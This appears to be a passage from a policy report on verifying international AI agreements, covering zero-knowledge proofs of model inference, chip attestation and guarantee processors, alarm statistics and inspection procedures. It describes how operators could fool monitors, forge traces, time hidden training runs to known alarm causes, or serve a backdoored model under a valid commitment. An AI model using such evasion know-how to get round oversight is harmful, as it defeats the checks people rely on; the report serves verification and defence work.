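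### How much faster proofs have become

Researchers have made proofs much faster since 2024. That year, the system zkLLM took about 15 minutes to prove the output of a model with 13 billion weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved inference on GPT-2, a much smaller model, in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than the earlier system ZKML. The open-source system VerInf produced the only previous proof for Llama 4 Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

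| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 15 minutes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds |
| NANOZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 8.6 minutes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 58 seconds, or 9 seconds each in batches of 24 |

These times come from different hardware. NANOZK ran on one ordinary processor, zkLLM on A100 chips, FlashProve on an H100, and VerInf on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine. The fairest comparison is probably between zkLLM and FlashProve, which proved computations involving 13 billion and 17 billion weights respectively. A single FlashProve proof is about 15 times faster, though its newer chip must account for some of the difference.

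NANOZK's headline figure of 43 seconds covers only one of GPT-2's 12 layers and includes setup. Wang expects the proving time per layer to stay constant for larger models, because it stayed at about six seconds when the layers became 12 times wider. That seems optimistic, because all the test layers fitted within a calculation of fixed size, and the layers of a frontier model probably would not.

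Proving still takes far more GPU time than inference. According to 孙's description of the technical report, proving a batch of 24 requests with FlashProve took about 72 times the GPU time that vLLM, a standard program for running models, needed to process the same text. The ratio was about 94 when vLLM ran at its highest tested load. Anthropic rounds this to 70–95 times. The comparison covers only prefill. Decode usually takes longer, so the ratio could be lower for requests with long answers.

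Even an overhead of 94 times is a large improvement. Earlier in 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) put the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more and described full proofs as still infeasible. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois was more optimistic at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, and described how the gap had been closing over two years. Real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

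### Proving a sample of the answers

The added cost is the share of outputs proved multiplied by the overhead. At 80 times the cost of inference, proving 1% of outputs adds

0.01 × 80 = 0.8,

or 80%, to the computing bill.

| Share of outputs proved | Added to the bill | Extra chips for a site with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000% | 8 million |
| 1% | 80% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 800 |

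It would be hard to persuade a provider to prove even 0.1% of its outputs. However, the 3,200 random checks in the earlier sampling example would be enough at a site of any size, so a verifier doesn't need to check a fixed percentage.

FlashProve takes about 223 seconds to prove 24 requests, so proving 3,200 would take a little over eight hours on one H100. Real requests are longer, and frontier models may be larger. With the earlier example's 6,000 tokens per request and 100 billion weights in use, the proofs would take about 12 days on one H100, or about three hours on 100 of them, if proving time grew in proportion. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is about 0.01% of a day's computing. The actual time would be longer, because part of a model's work grows faster than the length of the text.

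As with recomputation, the verifier would choose which records to check from those the provider had already committed to. A proof gives a clear pass or fail, whereas comparisons such as DiFR have to allow for rounding.

FlashProve can't yet do this for ordinary traffic because its 1,024-token limit is too low for the average request. The startup Attestable has announced a system with a 16,000-token limit, though it labels its benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

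Anthropic suggests that proofs could also show that a search found nothing. Before releasing software, a developer could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens examining a code change without finding a flaw. FlashProve proved 39 reply tokens a second in one test, and at that rate one H100 would take about seven hours to prove a million tokens. Such a search would also need a much higher limit on text length.

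### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof, like a rerun of the calculation, covers only the declared calculation. A regulator could use proofs to confirm that a company had served customers over a given period, but they would not show whether the company was also training another model at the time.

The commitment also shows only that the provider used the same weights each time. A provider could commit to a weaker model than the one it advertised, or to one with a hidden backdoor, and still produce a valid proof for every answer. Independent evaluators can partly address this by requiring proofs while they test the model and publishing the commitment those proofs matched. The provider then couldn't show evaluators a safe model and serve customers a different one under the same commitment.

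Quantization creates a further mismatch. Anthropic took a public version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted its calculations to whole numbers. A provider might normally serve a more precise version, which would sometimes choose a different token, so an honest provider could be unable to prove its own answer. It could serve the whole-number version instead, but the evaluators would need to test that version too.

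The software might also not match the theory. Anthropic's team wrote a verifier in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the verifier accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The faster verifier, written in C++, agreed with it on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that generates proofs has no formal checks. Errors there mainly endanger the provider, because a mistake in the masking could leak information about its weights.

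The proof hides the weights, but the person checking it sees the prompt and the answer. That is fine for a customer checking their own conversation, but a foreign inspector would be reading other people's. A future system could instead prove statements about a hash of the text. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists the sealed facility as its tentative first choice and zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, if they mature.

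The delay between an answer and its proof is also a security risk. A customer could act on a tampered reply before discovering the problem, and leaked information can't be taken back.

### Cheaper checks and what they assume

Other methods cost less because the verifier accepts a stronger assumption or gives up some secrecy.

| Method | What the verifier must assume | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
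| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the verifier's software are sound | Only the provider |
| Random path through the model | Different models leave different traces, which nobody can forge | The verifier sees a small part |
| Two competing servers | At least one server is honest | Both servers |
| DiFR | Cheating changes the output more than rounding does | Whoever reruns the model |

Anchuri and colleagues designed the random-path check. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The verifier picks one number in the output layer and checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it. The verifier then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input layer. Checking isolated numbers would be less reliable, because differences between two models tend to appear only in the later layers.

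This takes the provider milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, no substantially different model passed, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. But these experiments don't rule out a better forgery. The basic guarantee covers only models that behave very differently, so a lightly altered copy with a rare backdoor might pass. The method would suit a company worried that its supplier is using a cheaper model, but it would be risky to rely on against a government.

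Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method in which two servers run the same request. If their answers differ, the verifier repeatedly halves the calculation to find the first step where they disagree, and then checks only that step. A dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds. If two rival states ran the servers, each would have a reason to expose the other's cheating, but neither would want to give the other its model's weights.

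*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes adding verification to systems that run a model on private data without revealing the data. The check adds little overhead to these systems, but they already have a large overhead, so the approach mainly suits someone who would use one for privacy anyway. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a chip, slow inference much less than zero-knowledge proofs do, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

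## Monitoring built into the chip

A chip with the right hardware could report what it had run and use far less computation than a cryptographic proof does. It could even block work that breaks a rule. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that monitoring is too easy to tamper with unless engineers anchor it in the hardware. It also calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, though this is less true since FlashProve. A component that handles everything entering and leaving a chip could also detect undeclared work, which a proof cannot do. However, a rival state may not trust whoever makes the component.

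### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation means that hardware signs a statement about itself. On an AI chip it works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. Each time the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware (the low-level software that controls it).
3. A verifier sends a random number, so that the operator can't replay an old report.
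4. The chip signs a report containing that number and hashes of the software it has loaded.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record and compares the hashes with an approved list.

Nvidia's H100 already has such a key and can produce such reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A valid report shows what software a chip with that key loaded. It doesn't show what the chip did next, so the software has to record that itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures, but the operator doesn't have to use this software for every job.

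### Secure enclaves and physical access

A secure enclave is meant to stop even a machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Attestation lets outsiders check what is running there. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country could use an enclave to test another's model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

Training a frontier model this way would need an enclave that spans thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated this a year later but relied on the same account, so the claim may be out of date.

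Physical security is a more lasting problem. Researchers have broken current enclaves when they had physical access to the machines, and a prover under a treaty always has that access. A prover who extracted a chip's key could use it to fake the chip's location and to sign genuine-looking reports about software that never ran.

Petrie and Aarne think enclaves may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. For verification between states, they would combine enclaves with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence work. Most treaty designs don't depend on the chip alone. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include checks on the chip.

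### Counting operations on the chip

The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter computation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this option as the weakest against a determined cheater, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. Another design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. According to the same review, blocks this small probably do not leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

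Metering a cluster is harder than metering a chip, because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a list of every chip that contributed to its data, with a separate count for each. When a chip combines two lists, it keeps the higher count for each contributor. The list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

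If the training data was generated by a model running on metered chips, this count could include that model's work, which an ordinary training record leaves out. The count might miss work whose results the developer discarded, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem.

A developer could also try to reset the count by bringing back a half-trained model disguised as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could certify large amounts of incoming data, or that the chips could reject it until it was several months old. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and at least 27 months of waiting.

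### Slower links between groups of chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips could therefore hold back training and leave inference almost unaffected. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else.

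One proposal would limit outside links to 1 gigabyte a second. For a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, an update is about 200 gigabytes and would take 200 seconds to send. That delay would severely slow a training run that exchanged updates every few seconds. But the scattered sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and at that interval the delay would add only about 9% to the training time.

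A tighter limit would work better. If each of the 128 chips generates 2,000 tokens a second, their total output is only about 1 megabyte of text a second. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would leave room for prompts and raise the time per update to about five and a half hours. Developers could respond by sending smaller updates less often, so a verifier would probably have to keep lowering the limit.

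*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates link limits built into chips as speculative, while Scher and Thiergart find bandwidth limits especially promising. These judgements are compatible because Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough if inspectors can watch the hardware. The inspectors wouldn't need to see the operator's code.

### Licences that expire

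A licensed chip would carry an allowance of computation or time. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new licence signed by a regulator or another agreed authority. In one proposal, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take about eight years.

A verifier could renew licences only for operators who supply other evidence of what their chips did, since an expired licence doesn't show this. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to add licences to existing chips. Manufacturers would have to cooperate, because the chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. Someone with physical access might still get a chip to run unsigned firmware, so a licensing system meant to bind a state would probably need new chip hardware.

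### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose combining these functions in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, in a sealed enclosure that also holds the chip and its memory. It could inspect the data and instructions going in and out, check them against agreed rules, and sign a claim such as "this model used less than 10^26 operations" without revealing the exact number. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the signing key and could also blow fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

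The guarantee processor could recalculate a random share of the AI chip's results, so the check wouldn't depend on trusting the AI chip. The processor could also be much slower than the chip. Double-checking one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Like a rerun, this would verify only the computation, not what the user plans to do with the result.

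Replacing a server's network card might be the quickest way to add such a processor to existing machines. The card handles traffic to other servers and can read the AI chip's memory. Amazon already fits its own cards in Nvidia systems. The new card would not have direct access to traffic on the faster links inside a rack.

### How long deployment would take

If monitoring requires new silicon, Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would replace the older ones in frontier work between the summer of 2030 and the end of 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a similar total of six to eight years or more, but this only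 weakly confirms the estimate because Aarne helped produce the figures behind both.

| Mechanism | What it shows or does | What it needs | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Shows what software a chip loaded | Current chips | Available now, with weak physical security |
| Secure enclave | Shows that approved code ran in private | Current chips | Available now for small jobs |
| Compute meter | Counts operations behind a result | New silicon for a secure version | About 4–8 years |
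| Link limit | Keeps groups of chips from training together | Modified network equipment, or new silicon | Near term for network equipment |
| Expiring licence | Slows or stops a chip without approval | New firmware, or new silicon | Sooner for firmware, about 4–8 years for silicon |
| FlexHEG | Checks or enforces many rules | Added hardware, or new silicon | Under 2 years to develop an add-on, about 4–8 years for silicon |

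The two-year figure is Scher and Thiergart's estimate for designing and testing one version, before anyone installs it. Progress has been slower than advocates hoped. A 2024 memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website set a goal of having "guaranteeable chips" by the end of 2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had manufactured either the flexHEG design or the scattered security blocks, or tested them against physical attack. It rates both as needing research and development, its label for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it relies on power measurements, so the rating still seems fair. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also calls flexHEGs conceptual, and recommends developing licences and fixed groups of chips in parallel.

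### The problem of a chip that both sides trust

A state cannot be sure that a chip its rival designed or made has no hidden functions. The prover may worry that a chip made in the verifier's country leaks secrets or shuts down on command, and the verifier may worry that a chip made in the prover's country underreports what it does.

Baker and colleagues point out that checking the finished chip against its design isn't enough, because the design itself could contain a backdoor. The designer usually also controls the key that signs firmware updates, and could use it to change a chip that had passed every test. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others that found no single check on a chip's design or manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon once the chip is in use.

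In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival states could work together to review an existing design for a guarantee processor or create a new one. This processor would be much easier to review than a whole AI chip, and open-source security processors such as OpenTitan already exist. Reviewers would ask for a reason for every design choice, because a deliberate weakness can look innocent. For example, people have speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

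Inspectors would then have to check that the factory made what the reviewers approved. If they take apart and image one chip in every 1,000, and always recognise a compromised one, they have about a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 1% chance of detecting a batch of ten. This may be acceptable for enforcing a cap on computation, because ten chips can't train a frontier model, but a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a model out.

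Tamper-evident enclosures can reveal tampering after a chip leaves the factory, but not a backdoor built in before then. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but don't know what this would cost per device. To be secure enough for verification, an enclosure only has to make it very hard to open thousands of devices without leaving marks that inspectors would find. It also has to let out the heat from a chip that may use 1,200 watts. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong.

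Redundant processors could protect against a hidden function in either side's hardware. Each side would supply one processor, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. Neither side could then produce a false report alone, but either could lock the device by having its processor give a different output. With three processors from different makers and a majority vote, one bad processor couldn't lock the device, though the rivals would have to agree on a third supplier. Both sides would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures from different makers.

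Gateway designs like the one by Cankaya and colleagues don't need a shared chip. They reveal less about what happens inside the building, but they avoid the hardest of these disputes and work with existing chips. They seem like a better basis for an agreement in the next few years than a new processor that both sides must trust.

### Whether the chip should enforce the rule

If a chip only reports violations, someone still has to punish the violators. Petrie and colleagues argue that enforcement built into the chip could work where punishment fails, such as against terrorists who don't fear it or states powerful enough to resist it. Built-in enforcement would also make an agreement harder to leave, although a state with its own chip factories could start making chips without it.

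Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a global system of this kind could be abused. Their main safeguard is to require several states to sign any change to the rules, but it is hard to choose how many. Guarantee processors might block a chip that had gone about three months without an update, so if every state had to sign, one government could stop everybody's chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, it could impose rules on the rest. They propose a basic set of rules as a fallback.

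Reliability is another concern. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta to estimate that chips have one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of use. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about 13 failures a year. Some might need only a restart, but a technician couldn't replace a broken part without breaking the seal, so the rack would need spare chips. A false tamper alarm would be worse if it destroyed the hardware.

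Manufacturers could also lose sales to buyers who fear a foreign government might switch off their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development, and built-in controls could have the same effect. Each lost sale might then mean one more chip without monitoring. But Petrie and colleagues argue that stronger security could open markets that export rules would otherwise restrict. Chips that only report would probably be easier to sell, since nobody could use the reporting function to turn them off.

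## Deciding whether an alarm is a violation

Someone has to decide what an alarm means, whether it comes from a chip, a power meter or a rerun of old requests. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives three possible causes of a hash that fails to match: the operator hid something, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. The mismatch looks the same in all three cases. If the verifier accepts "malfunction" too readily, cheaters will use it as an excuse, but if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous evidence.

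A stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean a more serious violation. In Kimpson's tests, hidden training, open training and harmless non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range. The monitor also flagged a run that threw away every update and so trained nothing.

### How many alarms to expect

That monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce

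100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

If each alarm took an inspector an hour to investigate, the site would need 11,000 inspectors on duty at all times. The true alarm rate is very uncertain. The only alarm observed came while the chip was idle, and Kimpson's upper bound for idle chips is 0.6 alarms an hour, which would mean 60,000 an hour at this site.

A verifier could ignore most false alarms by looking for alarms that occur together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds and chips raise them independently. In a group of 1,000 chips, an average of 0.3 would be in alarm at any moment, and ten at once would almost never happen by chance. A hidden run across the group would set off alarms on nearly all the chips, but a software update that changed how they all behaved could do the same.

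Evidence can also build up over time. The site-wide power detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated scores five-minute recordings. At a false alarm rate of 1% per recording, an honest site would have about three false alarms a day, so they keep a running score instead of reacting to each one. For every recording they calculate p, the chance that honest work would look at least as suspicious, and multiply the running score by

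1 / (2√p).

The score starts at 1. A suspicious recording with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.64 multiplies it by about 0.6. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, which takes five recordings in a row with p = 0.01. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. A simulation of 2,000 honest days produced three false alarms, close to the two expected. But the bound assumes that honest recordings are independent, and faultless equipment at a real site might produce suspicious-looking recordings for weeks.

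A verifier could keep a list of known innocent causes for each site and dismiss alarms that match it. One such cause is a regular fluctuation that Kimpson and colleagues found on an A100, which came from the card's own power management. Physicists searching for gravitational waves use the same method to discard signals that match known interference. However, an operator who saw the list could time a hidden training run to match one of the entries.

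### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

P(violation | alarm) = v × d / [v × d + (1 − v) × f].

Here v is the share of checks that involve a violation, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a violation, and the detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. In 100,000 checks, it would catch 95 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be violations.

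Suppose the verifier follows up each alarm with a second test that has the same error rates but fails for unrelated reasons. The second test would confirm about 90 of the 95 genuine alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed alarms would be genuine. However, the verifier would miss about five more violations than with the first test alone.

| Share of checks with a violation | Genuine alarms after one test | Genuine alarms after two independent tests |
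|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |

The second test helps much less if the same fault can cause false alarms in both. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, about 500 would remain, and only 15% of the confirmed alarms would be genuine. Two detectors clamped to the same power cable would make a poor pair. A power meter and a rerun of recorded requests would be better, because an odd power reading doesn't affect whether the rerun gives the recorded answers.

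Nobody knows how often states would break an AI agreement, and rivals would probably assume very different rates. They could at least jointly measure the detector's error rates before using it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chooses its false alarm rate before testing whether nuclear material is missing. It generally picks a low rate, such as 1%, to limit the number of cases its staff must investigate.

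### What would deter a cheater

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of exposure keeps states from trying. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* developed this idea for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other carry out a calculation together. Most earlier protocols guarded either against parties who follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or against parties who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught.

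Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of detecting a cheater, called the deterrence factor. In one protocol, a party sends two encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other party opens one at random to check it. If one copy is false, the chance of detection is 1/2. With ten copies, the deterrence factor rises to 9/10. The simplest version takes only about twice as much work as a protocol that relies on everyone following the rules. Checking a random sample of a data centre's records also takes little work, because a cheater risks being caught even if not every record is checked.

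Cankaya's overview turns this into a rule for AI agreements. Cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

To deter a violation that would gain the violator 100 units, the loss from exposure has to exceed 200 units if the chance of detection is 50%, or 500 if it is 20%. These detection chances are realistic for an inspectorate, since the IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection.

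Detection doesn't deter a cheater who can explain it away. Suppose a test catches 90% of violations, but officials attribute two-thirds of those to malfunction. The effective chance of detection is then 30%, and the loss from exposure has to exceed 333. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never flag an honest party as a cheater, because otherwise a real cheater could blame an anomaly in the protocol. A power meter with a 1% false alarm rate falls far short of this standard, though exact reruns might come close. Aumann and Lindell also address the excuse that a computer crashed. Each party can save its inputs and incoming messages to disk before replying, so an honest party can restart where it left off.

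The evidence may also have to convince other countries. In the original model, an honest party cannot prove to a judge that the other party cheated. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its own data and nobody can fake to frame an innocent party. In a data centre, two contradictory records signed by the operator would be similar evidence. A recording from the verifier's own power meter would not, because the verifier could have faked it.

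The rule is less reassuring when the cheater is a state. As Cankaya's overview points out, a state can secretly rehearse an evasion on a copy of the monitoring equipment and try it on the real equipment only once it works. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI might also accept almost any penalty.

### From a mismatch to a finding

*How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes an agreement's rules and technical tools from the institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and assesses only the tools. Researchers have written much less about the institution, but existing proposals and nuclear practice suggest a procedure like this:

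1. The verifier repeats the test on different machines with different software, and adds an independent test. A random memory error in the checking machine should disappear. An error in the checking software should also appear on work that both sides know to be honest.
2. If the mismatch remains, the operator explains it and enters more data into the sealed facility.
3. If the explanation is inadequate, inspectors visit the site to examine the chips, seals and wiring and to interview staff. They also check a larger sample of the site's records.
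4. The verifier refers an unresolved case to a joint body, which hears the technical evidence and the operator's reply.
5. The joint body finds a violation, an innocent cause or too little evidence to decide, and applies consequences that the parties agreed in advance.

In the example with 1,094 alarms, about 100 would get past the first step.

Baker and colleagues suggest making the second step gradually more intrusive. The sealed facility could at first release only a yes-or-no answer, and later a few kilobytes of data. The operator's own staff would examine the records before any foreign inspector did, and reading the code directly would be a last resort.

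Operators will often blame alarms on broken hardware, and a verifier can check whether they do so too often. At the failure rate mentioned earlier, one per 50,000 hours of use, 100,000 chips would have about 1,460 failures a month. An operator who blamed 3,000 mismatches a month on broken chips would have to explain why the number was about twice what the failure rate predicts.

During an investigation, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off the suspect chips. This would stop any violation on them, but a false alarm would be expensive. Pausing 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state can't commit a large violation through many small, doubtful ones.

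### Who decides, and what if access is refused

The verifier's technical staff could handle the first three steps, but declaring that a state broke an agreement is a political decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives that decision to an Executive Council. Any party can raise a concern and request a challenge inspection of another party. The council can ask the treaty's technical body for more documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can reprimand the state or act to prevent dangerous AI activities.

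A council with only American and Chinese members would probably deadlock over any serious accusation. The two governments could give a third country the deciding vote, or each could reach its own conclusion after a joint hearing. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts to clear up ambiguities promptly. Such a commission could settle many technical disputes before either government took a public position.

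The verifier must also decide whom to blame. A customer may have broken the rule without the cloud provider knowing, or a company may have done so without its government knowing. Baker and colleagues propose requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they can often detect violations sooner than a foreign verifier can. A failure to report could then be a sign of complicity.

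If refusing access is itself a breach, as suggested earlier, the verifier can find a violation without first proving the original suspicion. The IAEA's list of possible anomalies includes tampering with its equipment and denying its inspectors access they have a right to. An anomaly justifies further investigation but doesn't by itself prove that anyone diverted nuclear material. The host can arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, but inspectors must still be able to resolve the question. For some visits, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice, but they can give two hours or less if they are already inspecting the site.

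Even two hours may be too long for an AI data centre, because an operator can delete a model in minutes. An agreement could require the operator to freeze its records and leave the chips untouched as soon as a request arrives. Any missed deadline would then be referred directly to the joint body.

### Six layers of evidence

Investigators are on firmer ground when several kinds of evidence agree. Each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe might eventually be able to check a whole agreement:

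| Layer | What it provides | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what ran | A flaw or backdoor in the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the traffic between chips | Encryption, if the prover withholds the key |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | A check that declared work explains the chips' activity | Imprecise readings, or forged work that passes the rerun |
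| Whistleblowers | Deliberate reports from insiders | A small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the prover's help | Good counterintelligence |

The last three layers could fail together, because a violation that involves only a few carefully vetted people leaves fewer insiders who could report it, be questioned or be recruited. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, but AI agents may reduce the number of people a secret project needs. The first three layers all monitor AI chips, so training spread across thousands of consumer devices would escape them, though it would probably involve many accomplices. The layers can also protect each other. For example, a state would need technicians to disable the taps, and one of them might talk.

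The whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the chance of detection were 95% for a false declaration, 95% for a declared job that broke the rules, 90% for undeclared work on known chips and 40% for a hidden cluster. A sensible cheater would use a hidden cluster, and the system would catch them about 40% of the time.

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, while the other three still need a lot of research. Their list of unsolved problems includes proving from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, detecting data designed to fool a rerun, and building tamper-proof server enclosures. They recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by world-class experts, and only then mass production. Close monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices in total.

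In early 2025, they found little or no work on most of these problems. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexHEG research and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based methods. The power experiments and tap designs of 2026 are progress, but testing by a well-funded opponent is harder and has barely begun.

### What arms control can teach

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later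 that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspections.

Better detectors can make this kind of bargaining easier. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, one of them is a nuclear test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Seven inspections would have a 7% chance of including the test. If better detectors ruled out 80 of the earthquakes, three inspections would have a 15% chance. For AI, a good second check on alarms might therefore be more useful than extra inspections, and easier for the host to accept.

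START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let each side inspect the other's bases directly, without an international agency. Baker and colleagues note that the host's staff accompanied inspectors at all times, an obvious precedent for data centres. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped an enemy choose targets. Declaring a data centre's location seems a modest concession by comparison.

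At some nuclear fuel plants, operators regularly submit records to a secure electronic mailbox, and IAEA inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. This resembles committing to records before knowing which ones the verifier will pick. The IAEA also inspects several plants at the same time so that one can't lend material to another and have it counted twice. Simultaneous inspections could also catch borrowed AI chips.

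These practices took time to develop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA did not settle on a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. Industry can also block inspections. In the 1990s, US drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

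Verifying AI development differs from verifying nuclear weapons in several ways. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can lock it up again, but they can never be sure they have found every copy of a model. Daley adds that better AI analysis would help a verifier detect violations but also infer more secrets from the same data, which could make the host less willing to share that data.

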